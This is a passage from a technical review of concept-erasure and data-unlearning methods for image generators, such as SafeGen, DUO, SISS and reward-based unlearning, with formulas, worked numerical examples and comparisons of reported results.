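| Co-Erasing | 53% | 40% | 56% | 87% | 60% | 48% |
| TICoE | 96% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 95% | 96% |

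Each figure seems to be based on about 50 pictures, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between Co-Erasing and TICoE is far larger. Guns themselves reappeared for 10% of adversarial prompts after Co-Erasing and 2% after TICoE. Unified Concept Editing preserved gun lookalikes nearly as well as TICoE, but guns reappeared for 36% of adversarial prompts.

Li and colleagues' own checks would not have revealed this problem. After erasing concepts from the models, they prompted them for the 100 everyday classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset and got the right object 93% of the time, but few of those classes resemble the erased concepts.

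Erasing with text alone also causes such damage. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) had already tested text-based erasers on lookalikes, for instance by erasing "cat" and asking for a tiger. A classifier recognised the lookalikes in 85.0% of images before erasure. Afterwards, it recognised them in 64% to 66% of images for four of the five methods and in 82.7% for the fifth, Unified Concept Editing. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erasing "cup" lowered accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% in every edited model. The pictures probably add to the damage, though, because Co-Erasing builds on ESD and did worse than ESD on all six lookalikes in the table.

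Adding more words to a description can also increase the damage to neighbouring concepts. When *Beyond Text Prompts* gave every method the same prompt bank for "gun", the camera score fell from 68% to 60% for ESD, from 87% to 40% for Unified Concept Editing and from 40% to 30% for Co-Erasing. A longer description, in words or pictures, evidently covers more of the neighbouring concepts.

TICoE's lead may come partly from tuning. Its camera score drops from 92% to 71% when λ is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and to 75% with 100 reference pictures instead of 200. Adversarial failures were 12% with 20 descriptions, 2% at the default setting and 20% with 40. This odd pattern suggests either chance or a default chosen to suit this test. Even the lowest of these camera scores is well above Co-Erasing's, so the advantage on lookalikes seems real, though smaller than the table suggests.

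### Without a word

TICoE cannot work without text. Its images supply only the latent, and the direction to move away from comes entirely from the difference the text makes. With an empty prompt, or a word with as little effect as "watermark" seems to have in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model learns to change nothing. A token from textual inversion could replace the prompt bank, but the paper doesn't test this.

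Co-Erasing can at least run on pictures alone, because a picture creates a difference even without text. Someone could supply photographs of a private person and leave out both the word and the refinement. But this would considerably damage other pictures, and Chen and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that the person would disappear. Chen and colleagues also tried using masks to mark the relevant area, but this still required language, because the masks came from a segmentation model that takes prompts such as "woman" and "man".

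The image branch also suits some unnamed things better than others. Li and colleagues chose it because they wanted pictures to convey what something is, not low-level features such as structure and texture. That is reasonable for nudity or a church, but a recurring texture or a compression defect consists almost entirely of such features, and four CLIP vectors may barely capture it.

Like the methods that learn a token, both train only conditional predictions, here conditioned on a word, a picture or both, so they may do little about concepts that appear unprompted. The unconditional prediction seems to matter a good deal for such concepts. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could still recover Van Gogh's style without text in 66% of tests after training only the text-conditioned prediction, but in only 2% after training only the unconditional one.

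## How can paired images show a model what to remove and what to keep?

A picture of a naked person in a forest contains nudity, a person and a forest, so an eraser that trains a model away from the whole picture also damages its ability to generate people and forests. Co-Erasing faced this ambiguity with churches and trees, and used a word to specify what to erase, which isn't possible for a concept without a name.

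A second picture can take the place of the word. If it shows the same person in the same forest, but dressed, the two pictures differ only in the nudity. The eraser pushes the model away from the first picture and towards the second. The effects on the person and the forest roughly cancel, while the effect on nudity remains. How well this works depends on how closely the pictures otherwise match. If the second forest is darker, the model also learns to generate darker forests.

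### Turning nudity into a mosaic

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeGen*, made their pairs by using a neural network to cover the exposed areas of 100 nude photographs with a thick mosaic. To each pair they added a randomly chosen everyday photograph of people, which doesn't match the other two images. These added photographs serve as a small retain set.

SafeGen changes only the self-attention layers, which receive no text, and trains them using only empty prompts. The aim is for the model to spoil nudity wherever it starts to form, whatever the user has typed. Li and colleagues also considered the U-Net's convolutional layers, which don't receive text either, but each of these processes only a small neighbourhood of the picture. In their experiments, editing self-attention alone worked better than editing all the layers that receive no text.

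Let zⁿ, zᵐ and zᵇ be the latents of the nude, mosaic and everyday pictures. The nude and mosaic latents receive the same noise ε. For a single time step, the losses amount to

L_mosaic = ‖ε̂(zₜⁿ, t) − (ε + zⁿ − zᵐ)‖²

L_keep = ‖ε̂(zₜᵇ, t) − ε‖²

and training minimises 0.1 · L_mosaic + 0.9 · L_keep.

The first loss trains the model to treat nudity as noise. Suppose one entry of the latent is 0.8 in the nude picture and 0.3 in the mosaic version, and the added noise is 0.4. The noisy value is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and the target for the noise prediction is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from 1.2 leaves 0.3, the value in the mosaic picture. Where the two pictures agree, such as in the background, the difference is zero and the target is just the added noise, as in ordinary training.

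This version simplifies the paper's formula, which compares the prediction at each step with the noise summed over all steps, probably because of a slip in the notation. The paper's formula also leaves out the scaling that diffusion models apply as they add noise. With that scaling, the difference zⁿ − zᵐ would be multiplied by √ᾱₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ), which makes it small when the picture is mostly noise.

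Li and colleagues explain the method's effect through the unconditional prediction, but the conditional prediction must change too. If training moved only the unconditional prediction towards the mosaic, by an amount d, the guided result would change by (1 − α)d, where α is the guidance strength. At α = 7.5 that is −6.5d, a strong push away from the mosaic. If both predictions move by d, the guided result also moves by d, as the method requires. Both predictions use the same self-attention layers, so the edit presumably carries over from the empty prompt to ordinary ones.

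### What the 99.4% measures

The next table gives the share of exposed body parts, as detected by NudeNet, that each method removed from the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also gives image quality on 25,000 harmless captions.

| Method | Removed, I2P sexual prompts | Removed, captions of pornographic images | CLIP score, harmless captions | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 0% | 24.56 | 20.05 |
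| ESD | 63.9% | 74.4% | 23.97 | 20.36 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 82.6% | 73.6% | 23.03 | 27.57 |
| SafeGen | 92.7% | 99.4% | 24.33 | 20.31 |

The 99.4% reduction is a fall from 4,533 exposed body parts to 27. The prompts were captions that an image-captioning model wrote for 56,000 pornographic pictures. The original count of 4,533 is surprisingly low for so many explicit prompts, so it may cover only a sample of them.

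The 92.7% on I2P is more relevant to content that appears unprompted, because many I2P prompts don't mention nudity. This is a strong result for a method that trains on 100 pairs and hardly affects harmless pictures. But the lead over ESD may be partly due to the choice of ESD variant. Li and colleagues describe ESD as changing the cross-attention layers, which suggests they ran ESD-x, whereas ESD's developers recommend ESD-u for nudity.

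NudeNet also counts a body part as removed when a mosaic hides it. SafeGen's model may still compose an explicit scene and then blur the exposed areas. That is enough to keep explicit pictures from users, but it would work poorly for watermarks, since few people would prefer a blurred patch to a watermark.

### Making a clean counterpart

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) presents DUO, a method that pairs each unsafe image with a safe, ordinary-looking version that the model itself generates.

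Changing a word in the prompt, say from "naked" to "dressed", and generating the picture again gives poor pairs of unsafe and safe images. The changed word influences every generation step, so the pose, the face and the background can all change even if the starting noise is the same. An eraser trained on such pairs would learn these accidental differences too.

DUO instead starts from the unsafe picture:

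1. Generate an unsafe image x⁻.
2. Add noise to it up to three quarters of the way to pure noise (t = 0.75T, where T is the last time step).
3. Remove the noise again while steering away from the unsafe concept. The result is the safe image x⁺.

At that point in Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the latent is about 0.24 times the picture plus 0.97 times the noise. Broad shapes and colours survive this much noise, but most detail is lost. The model therefore redraws the skin as clothing and keeps roughly the same composition.

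The third step needs a description of what to avoid, so DUO still depends on language to make its pairs. The difference between the images in each pair then defines what training removes.

### The preference loss

DUO adapts Diffusion-DPO, a method for training image generators on people's choices between two pictures. The safe image takes the role of the preferred picture. Training uses a frozen copy of the model and a trainable one, and compares how well each predicts the noise in a picture x:

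D(x) = ‖ε − ε̂_new(xₜ, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_old(xₜ, t)‖²

A negative D means that the trainable copy has become better at this picture, and a positive D means that it has become worse. The loss is

L_pref = −E log σ(−β [D(x⁺) − D(x⁻)])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

Before training, the two copies are identical, so both D values are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the frozen copy's error is 0.12 on both pictures, and training changes the new copy's error to 0.10 on the safe picture and 0.15 on the unsafe one. Then D(x⁺) = −0.02 and D(x⁻) = 0.03. With β = 100, the value inside σ is −100 × (−0.02 − 0.03) = 5, and the loss drops to 0.007.

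At that point further changes to the model barely lower the loss, so training slows down by itself. Fuchi and Takagi's method doesn't slow down this way, which is why they have to stop it so early. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner and keeps the model closer to the original.

An implementation of DUO needs a minus before the last term inside D(x⁻), the frozen copy's error on the unsafe picture. Park and colleagues print a plus there in their final formula, although an earlier definition has a minus. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with the minus. The sign becomes a plus only when someone multiplies out the brackets. With a plus inside D(x⁻), the value inside σ in the example would start at 100 × 0.24 = 24 instead of 0, so the loss would already be almost zero and the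 model would learn practically nothing.

### Protecting everything else

The preference loss depends only on the gap between D(x⁺) and D(x⁻). If the errors on both pictures rose, by 0.05 for the safe one and 0.10 for the unsafe one, the loss would be exactly the same as in the example, even though the model had become worse at both. DUO therefore adds a penalty:

L = L_pref + λ ‖ε̂_new(x_T, T) − ε̂_old(x_T, T)‖²

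The penalty keeps the model's output fixed at the last time step, where the input x_T is pure noise. No unsafe content is visible in pure noise, so the edit doesn't need to change the output there. The penalty needs no retain set, because anyone can produce noise. As printed in the paper, the minus sign at the front of the loss also applies to the penalty. This would reward the model for changing its output, which can't be what Park and colleagues intended.

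DUO also leaves the cross-attention layers untrained. If training could change them, the model could reduce the loss by ignoring the words that lead to nudity, and an adversarial prompt could then produce the same pictures with other words. With those layers fixed, training has to change how the model responds to the picture as it forms. This should help with content that appears unprompted. Park and colleagues also tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 3, where text and image tokens share attention layers, so the separation between text and image processing is less clear.

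### Nudity, violence and one odd score

Park and colleagues report that DUO blocked nudity about 90% of the time in tests with prompts designed to bring it back. DUO did less well on violence, which they divided into blood, suffering, guns and horror before making the image pairs.

The pairs may explain the weaker result. Nudity has an obvious counterpart, the same person wearing clothes, and a gun can be removed from someone's hand. But suffering depends on faces, posture and the situation, and horror often depends on lighting and mood across the whole picture. A counterpart without horror may need to change nearly everything, which again makes it unclear what the model should remove and what it should keep.

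Park and colleagues found no significant loss of quality on unrelated subjects, as measured by FID and CLIP score. One of their CLIP scores, 19.88, doesn't fit this conclusion, because a score that low would normally mean the pictures hardly match their captions. For comparison, SafeGen's spoiled pictures, which are meant not to match their explicit captions, score 17.16.

The 19.88 is probably a misprint. When Patel and colleagues ran DUO on two other generators, the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 30.61 to 30.42 on one and from 31.32 to 31.17 on the other (multiplied by 100 to match the usual scale). Results from different models can't prove that the figure is wrong, but a ten-point drop in a single setting would otherwise be hard to explain.

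### Few-step generators

Patel and colleagues applied paired training to distilled few-step generators. They made pairs the way DUO does, except that the model followed a prompt for the safe version when it removed the noise in the third step. The amount of added noise made little difference to the results.

The preference loss needs more adjustment. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the predicted clean picture:

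‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² = ((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ) · ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Some distilled models compute their output differently, for example by mixing part of the noisy input back in, so the two errors no longer correspond. Training on the noise error may then improve a quantity that doesn't determine the final picture.

Their method, CePU, instead measures how consistent the model's predictions are. It adds the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring time steps, has the model predict the clean picture from each, and takes the squared difference between the two predictions. The loss has the same form as before, but this difference replaces the noise error. Training reduces the difference for safe pictures and increases it for unsafe ones. A second term uses the safe pictures with their own prompts to keep the rest of the model unchanged.

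The table shows NudeNet's detections on I2P alone and on six prompt sets combined, including I2P. DreamShaper is a community version of Stable Diffusion, used here in a distilled form, and SD-Turbo is a distilled model from Stability AI. Both generated images in four steps without guidance.

| Method | I2P, DreamShaper | All six sets, DreamShaper | All six sets, SD-Turbo | CLIP score, SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
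| No erasure | 744 | 3,120 | 876 | 31.32 |
| ESD-u | 129 | 648 | 33 | 25.92 |
| DUO | 12 | 301 | 98 | 31.17 |
| CePU | 4 | 130 | 6 | 31.22 |

For nudity, the older preference methods work better on few-step models than Patel and colleagues claim. DUO removed 90% of nudity detections on DreamShaper and 89% on SD-Turbo, close to the rate in its original tests. On I2P, DUO did far better than ESD-u, which suggests that image pairs help with prompts that don't name the concept. ESD-u removed more than DUO on SD-Turbo but badly damaged the pictures.

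DUO's weakness is clearer with faces. After it erased Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper, a celebrity detector no longer recognised her in any picture, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 68% to 26%. With CePU it fell only to 55%. CePU's extra term for protecting other content may explain some of this advantage. The results also show that a matched pair doesn't always protect similar concepts. If Jolie's counterpart is a more generic face, the model may learn to make every famous face more generic.

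### Pairs made through captions

Autoregressive generators build a picture from a sequence of image tokens, predicting each one from those before it. Many have no cross-attention and don't work by removing noise, so most erasers for diffusion models don't apply to them. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adapts paired training to one such model, LlamaGen.

To make each pair, LlamaGen first draws a picture that contains the unwanted concept. A vision-language model describes everything in the picture, identifies the unwanted parts and writes a new caption without them. LlamaGen then draws the safe picture from this caption. The two pictures share the content kept in the new caption, but their layouts may differ, so they match less closely than DUO's pairs.

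Han and colleagues chose this approach because they consider edited pictures poorly suited to artistic styles. Editing works well for changing one area, but a style affects the whole picture, and partly noising a Van Gogh may leave much of the style in place.

To test whether the match matters, they replaced the safe pictures with pictures generated from empty prompts. The CLIP score for other artists' styles then fell from 26.92 to 25.18 after erasing Andy Warhol and from 26.85 to 24.58 after erasing Rembrandt. Warhol's style disappeared about equally well either way. Rembrandt's disappeared more thoroughly without the matched pictures, but in one example so did the embracing couple requested in the prompt. The matched picture therefore mainly protects what should stay, as the ambiguity argument predicts.

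The ordinary preference loss made LlamaGen's training collapse. Han and colleagues stabilised it by averaging over the image tokens instead of summing. They also dropped random words from the prompt during training, so the model would rely less on the wording and more on the difference between the pictures. On I2P, exposed body parts fell 82.9%, from 269 to 46. Another method, CRE, reached 47, but it left 34 exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE.

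The approach also works on FLUX.1-dev, where detections fell from 605 to 190. EraseAnything reached 199, and ESD only 506.

Protection of the other concepts was again uneven. After "automobile" was erased from LlamaGen, a classifier still recognised the other four test objects, all animals, 97% of the time. After "horse" was erased, the figure was 62%.

### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer generators can write legible text on signs and shirts, and that text can be offensive. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses pairs of images that differ only in one written word. For example, both images might show a panda holding the same sign, with a slur on one and a harmless word on the other.

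Kumar and colleagues store the model's internal activations while it draws the offensive version and reuse them for the harmless one, to keep everything else the same. They then give the model a noisy copy of the offensive picture with the original prompt and train it to produce the harmless picture. The loss resembles SafeGen's, but the target contains a new word instead of a mosaic. They train only the few attention layers that earlier research had linked to drawing text. When they trained all the attention layers that handle text in Stable Diffusion 3, the method suppressed offensive words much less.

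The prompt here contains the offensive word, so the word isn't an implicit concept like the lettering in Liu and colleagues' dataset. The pairs teach the model to write a different word, but they would not teach it to keep text off a blank wall.

The method also harms ordinary lettering. In a user study, recognition of offensive words fell from 79% to 27%, but recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83% to 55%. A likely reason is that the loss covers only offensive prompts, so it doesn't reward the model for writing harmless words correctly, whereas SafeGen and CePU both include a term for content that should stay. Poor matching can't be the cause, because the pictures in each pair match almost perfectly.

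### Could such pairs be made for a watermark?

No published erasure method appears to have used pairs of pictures with and without a watermark for training. The watermarked pictures are easy to get. Asking Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a watermark doesn't reliably produce one, but a detector can find watermarked pictures in the model's ordinary output, as Geom-Erasing already does.

The clean image in each pair is harder to make. DUO would have to steer the model away from the same ineffective word while removing the noise. An ordinary caption might be enough, because about nine in ten pictures from such captions have no watermark. But a large mark could leave a trace at 0.24 of its original strength, and the model might then redraw the mark. The rest of the picture would also change, possibly more than the mark does.

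Inpainting avoids both problems by redrawing only the marked area. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) compares ten differently worded prompts for the inpainting model on two collections of watermarked images, and all ten removed the marks effectively. The colour used to fill the area beforehand (white, black, grey or the average background colour) made almost no difference. However, a few results contained new, unwanted text. In a training pair, such text would teach the model to replace watermarks with stray lettering, so someone would have to run a text detector over the inpainted pictures and discard those with added text.

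A simpler method would be to paste a mark onto a clean picture. The two pictures would then match exactly everywhere else, and nobody would need a word for the mark, a detector or an inpainting model. Liu and colleagues made their QR-code pictures this way, though they used them to contaminate a dataset. For watermarks, the main risk is that pasted marks look different from the ones the model draws, which are often garbled. Training might then remove the tidy marks and leave the garbled ones.

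With either kind of pair, SafeGen's loss would need only a small change, with the clean picture replacing the mosaic. The model would then treat the watermark as noise and restore the background underneath. Training could use an empty prompt, and an edit to self-attention would affect every picture, whatever the prompt.

For other unnamed concepts, the difficulty is deciding what the clean picture should show. For a compression defect, it is obviously the same picture without the defect. For a private person, it could be the same photograph with a different face, which requires a description of the replacement, such as "a woman", but not the person's name. Patel and colleagues point out that an object has no natural counterpart, and for objects they drop the safe half of the preference loss, keeping only the term that protects other classes. Across ten object classes, recognition of the erased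 class fell from 64% to zero on average, while recognition of the others fell from 62% to 61%. Those classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, have little in common, so unmatched pictures may protect other classes less well when they closely resemble the erased one.

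## How can a concept be removed with no text at all?

Image pairs can replace the word for an unwanted concept, but most methods of making the pairs still use words to describe the clean image or what to avoid. Some generators accept no text, and researchers have found other ways to specify what to remove from them.

### Finding a direction for a fringe

A generative adversarial network (GAN) and the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) both turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Researchers call this list a latent too, although it isn't a compressed picture like the latent in Stable Diffusion. Similar latents give similar pictures, and moving a latent in one direction often changes one feature, for instance by adding glasses to a face.

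Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, used such directions to remove features from finished generators. The user looks at generated faces and clicks on those with, say, a fringe. The method then subtracts one average latent from another:

d = mean(latents with the feature) − mean(latents without it)

For a new latent z, the projection p = d·z / ‖d‖ measures how far z lies in that direction. If p reaches a threshold τ, the method treats the picture as having a fringe.

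Real latents can contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the selected faces have an average latent of (1.2, 1.6) and the others (0, 0). Then d = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The two averages have projections of 2 and 0, so let τ be halfway between them, at 1. A new latent z = (3, 1.5) has the projection 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3, which is 2 above the threshold. Moving it back by 2 gives

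z′ = (3, 1.5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, −0.1)

The projection of z′ is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the threshold. Both points have the same coordinate, −1.5, at right angles to the direction, so any feature that depends only on that coordinate does not change.

The formula in the paper subtracts (p − τ) · d without first scaling d to length 1. In this example, it would move z to (0.6, −1.7), with a projection of −1, well past the average face without a fringe. Anyone implementing the method should scale d first.

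Retraining uses a frozen copy of the generator and a trainable one. When a latent z is below the threshold, the trainable copy learns to reproduce the frozen copy's picture for z. When z is above the threshold, the trainable copy learns to produce the frozen copy's picture for z′ instead. The frozen copy's pictures for z and z′ form a matched pair that requires no text description.

The table shows the results for StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of faces.

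| Feature | Share of faces, before | Share of faces, after | FID, before | FID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe | 4.48% | 0.26% | 20.97 | 25.88 |
| Beard | 21.96% | 1.37% | 20.93 | 25.12 |
| Hat | 2.10% | 0.12% | 21.00 | 24.75 |
| Glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | 20.86 | 23.86 |

Some increase in FID is unavoidable, because the reference photographs still contain the feature. For a second GAN, Moon and colleagues compared their method with training on photographs without fringes. Their method left a fringe on 0.42% of faces, with an FID of 49.82, compared with 0.49% and 51.37 for the model trained on those photographs.

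In these tests, the same classifier stood in for the user and did the final count. A separate study with 13 graduate students avoided this problem. Each student spent about five minutes marking glasses in 500 pictures, and the method then retrained StyleGAN on that student's choices. When the students later sorted a mix of pictures from the original and retrained models, they found glasses in an average of 48 from the original and 3 from the retrained one.

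The students also compared pictures that the two models generated from the same latent. In only 45% of pairs did nothing change apart from the glasses, and in 12% more than two other things changed. People with glasses tend to be older in the training photographs, so the direction for glasses also points towards old age. The same ambiguity arose with churches and trees. Clicking on pictures doesn't resolve it unless the user also includes young people with glasses and old people without them.

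The retrained model hasn't lost the feature completely. Moon and colleagues searched near each latent for another that would produce a fringe. This raised the share of images with a fringe in one retrained GAN from 0.96% to 5.54%, more than the 3.54% that the original model produced without an attack.

This method uses no text, so it could also target an unnamed texture if the generator's latents have a direction for it. Moon and colleagues expect it to work for any generator with a latent space, but they tested only GANs and VAEs. A diffusion model starts from noise with as many entries as the picture it produces, and it's unclear whether a single direction in that noise would correspond to a fringe.

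### Forgetting particular training images

For diffusion models without text, most research has instead dealt with data unlearning, which makes a model forget chosen training images. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal this way: after forgetting k of its n training images, the model should behave as if it had been trained only on the other n − k.

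The simplest approach is to continue training on the remaining images, but this does little to make the model forget the others. Gradient ascent, which Fuchi and Takagi apply to the text encoder, makes the loss on the forget set larger:

maximise L_forget = E ‖ε − ε̂(aₜ, t)‖²

where aₜ is a noisy version of an image a from the forget set.

This loss is unbounded and its gradient grows with the error, so the updates tend to get larger as training goes on. The model uses the same weights for every other picture, so it soon loses the ability to draw anything.

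*Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in models that fill in missing parts of a picture. It replaces the unlimited objective with a fixed target, training the model to process a forget image as if it were random noise. EraseDiff similarly trains diffusion models' predictions on forget images towards random values. A fixed target prevents the loss from growing without limit, but it still teaches the model to make wrong predictions.

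Alberti and colleagues combine gradient ascent with ordinary training in a method called Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS). It starts from an identity, in which L_all is the average loss over all n images:

L_retain = n/(n − k) · L_all − k/(n − k) · L_forget

SISS multiplies the last term by 1 + s, which adds a controlled amount of gradient ascent. During training, it adjusts s so that the gradient from the forgetting term is about a tenth as long as the one from the retaining term. With small enough steps, the combined update still lowers the loss on the remaining images.

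Computing both losses would normally take two passes through the network. SISS takes one. It picks a training image x and a forget image a, chooses between them at random, and adds noise to the chosen one to get m. The network makes a single prediction for m, and the method compares it with the noise that would have turned x into m and with the noise that would have turned a into m. It weights the comparison with x by

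w(x) = q(m | x) / (½ q(m | x) + ½ q(m | a))

where q is the probability density of getting m from each image. The weight for a has the same form. If m is three times as likely to have come from x as from a, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Neither can exceed 2, which keeps the training stable. *Adaptive-lambda Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores in Machine Unlearning for DDPMs and VAEs* (2025) compares the random choice to a coin toss and develops a version with adaptive odds.

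Alberti and colleagues tested this on a diffusion model trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs, erasing six faces in separate runs. To measure forgetting, they added noise to the forgotten photograph, let the model restore it and compared the result with the original. They measured similarity with SSCD, a score from a tool for detecting copied images that is close to 1 for a near-exact copy.

| Method | Similarity to the forgotten face | FID |
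|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Further training on the other faces | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 334.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 117.8 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 |
| SISS with two passes | 0.32 | 20.1 |

Gradient ascent has the lowest similarity only because the model no longer draws recognisable faces. Among the methods that kept picture quality, only the two versions of SISS made the model forget the face. The one-pass version halves the computation but does slightly worse on both measures.

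A second experiment comes closer to an implicit concept. Alberti and colleagues added one picture of a T-shirt to a dataset of handwritten digits, repeated until it made up 1% of the data. The trained model drew the T-shirt in 0.74% of its pictures. After SISS it drew none in samples of 30,720 pictures. But further training on digits alone lowered the rate to 0.04%, so for an out-of-place image like this one, training on clean data is enough to remove most occurrences.

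### Which steps have to change

SISS often leaves visible damage where the forgotten face used to be. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2026) traces this to forgetting at every time step. In the first steps, near pure noise, a diffusion model sets the broad content of a picture. In the middle steps it moves towards a particular image, and in the last steps it only refines the details. Forgetting in those last steps comes too late to change whose face appears, so it mainly damages the details.

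They therefore applied the forgetting loss only to steps 250 to 750 out of 1,000, where step 1,000 is pure noise. They also filtered fine detail out of the loss. With SISS, an automatic rating of the replacement faces' attractiveness rose from 4.09 to 5.52, while similarity to the forgotten face hardly changed (0.336 before and 0.345 after). FID on other faces stayed about the same. The changes did not help plain gradient ascent, whose FID was 360 without them and 375 with them.

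The best steps depend on what triggers the image. For Stable Diffusion prompts that reproduce a memorised training picture, Park and Park had more success with steps 750 to 1,000, where the prompt has its strongest effect. A watermark that appears regardless of the prompt might behave more like the case without text, though nobody seems to have tested this. The filter may work poorly for a faint watermark or a compression defect, because the model needs to forget fine detail in those cases.

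### Forgetting pictures or what they share

Data unlearning is meant to leave a concept in place if other training images also show it. Alberti and colleagues want the model to stop generating the forgotten images unless it could have learned to make them from the remaining ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training images have a watermark, and the model must forget 100 of those 1,000. A model trained on the other 9,900 images would still have seen 900 watermarked ones, or 9.1% of its data instead of 10%. After successful unlearning, the model should therefore draw watermarks almost as often as before.

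Park and Park tested how far forgetting spreads by examining the five photographs most similar to each forgotten face. The average similarity score for the model's restorations of these photographs was 0.8817 before SISS and 0.8812 afterwards. This is a good result for someone who wants a single photograph removed, but it means forgetting a few examples won't remove what they share with the rest.

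Removing the watermark this way would require a forget set containing all 1,000 marked pictures, and the model should then also lose anything it learned only from those pictures. Moon and colleagues avoid removing whole images for this reason. The loss would be smaller if the retain set showed the same subjects without watermarks, because the two terms in SISS would then pull in opposite directions on everything except the mark, much as image pairs do.

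Data unlearning is a better fit for a private person's face, because forgetting every photograph of the person leaves the model with little to learn the face from. However, the similarity score compares the output with only one photograph, so it doesn't show whether the model can still draw the person in a different pose. Data unlearning also depends on what the generator takes as input, and *PIU* had to adapt SISS to work on a model that draws faces from identity embeddings.

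### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning can define the target with a score for each generated picture. A detector can supply the score, and nobody has to collect clean pictures or name the concept. Every denoising step includes some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to many different pictures. Training makes the random choices that led to high scores more likely.

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, use two scoring networks. A reward model looks at the finished picture and gives it a reward r. To erase cats, for instance, r is ten times the probability that the picture doesn't show a cat. A second network, the critic V, looks at the unfinished picture and predicts the reward it will eventually receive. The update is

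∇J = E Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · (r − V(xₜ, c, t))

If the critic predicts 6 and the picture scores 9, training makes that step more likely, with a weight of 3. If the picture scores 2, the weight is −4 and the step becomes less likely. Without the critic, the weights would be 9 and 2, so training would push both steps up and favor the better one only by pushing it harder, which makes the updates much noisier.

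The critic's task is hard because early pictures are almost entirely noise. When Vysotskyi and colleagues tested it on pictures from all stages, it picked the right one of 20 object classes 43% of the time, compared with 30% for a version that didn't receive the time step. Their only evidence that the critic improves training comes from a different goal, making pictures more attractive, so its contribution to erasure is less certain.

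Neither network needs text to score a picture. The formula includes the prompt c, but the critic as described uses only the decoded picture and the time step. Training does use text prompts, which describe the unwanted content so that the model produces it often enough to learn from. For nudity, a vision-language model generated these prompts from explicit pictures.

Vysotskyi and colleagues erased each of the 20 object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5. On average, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object in 95.4% of pictures and still recognised the other objects in 81.6%. Earlier published figures for ESD are 92.2% and 55.8%. SalUn erased less, at 86.9%, but preserved the other objects much better, at 96.4%. The new method has no retain set, which may explain the difference. After it erased fish, recognition of the other classes fell to 65%.

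After erasure, NudeNet detected nudity 40 times on I2P, compared with 743 times for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 123 for ESD. The best method in that comparison had 18 detections.

### A score that depends on text

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) scores only finished pictures, using a reward with two parts. The safety part is an image classifier's probability of neutral content minus twice its probability of pornography. The other part depends heavily on text. A captioning model describes the generated picture, a filter deletes sexual words from the caption, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the remaining words. CLIP also compares the picture with the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth".

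On I2P, ForceForget reduced NudeNet's detections from 810 to 38, and ESD reduced them to 133. SafeGen left 405, although it removed over 90% in its developers' test. The difference may be because this count covers all of I2P and includes feet, bellies and armpits. ForceForget worsened FID from 19.59 to 26.73.

Two smaller tests are more relevant to unprompted content. Han and Li used prompts containing artists' names and phrases such as "painting of lust personification", for which the original model produced nudity in 34% of pictures. After erasure, it produced none in roughly 150 pictures. They also gave the model a nude picture to modify, along with a prompt for a naked person. ForceForget's output was free of nudity 96.4% of the time, compared with 12.4% for ESD. The edit therefore still works when the unwanted content comes from a picture as well as the prompt.

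ForceForget also erases objects and artistic styles, but Han and Li drop the image classifier for these and keep only the text-based part. After they erased "church", which ESD had only partly removed, a classifier recognised no churches. This version depends on language as much as most other erasers do, so it would be of little use for an unnamed concept.

### Satisfying the scorer without losing the concept

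A model trained on a score can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. It might draw nudity in a form the detector doesn't recognise, or ignore the prompt. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't test for it directly. They use different detectors for training and evaluation, and the low counts in the evaluation make it unlikely that the model learned only to exploit a weakness of the training detector. Detectors can share weaknesses, though, especially if they were trained on similar pictures.

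Adversarial prompts give some idea of what remains in the model. None of the nudity prompts in one benchmark succeeded as written, but 9.7% did after an attacker optimised them. For ESD, 20.4% succeeded as written and 76.1% after optimisation. Vysotskyi and colleagues accept that their method may redirect the model away from a concept without removing its internal representation.

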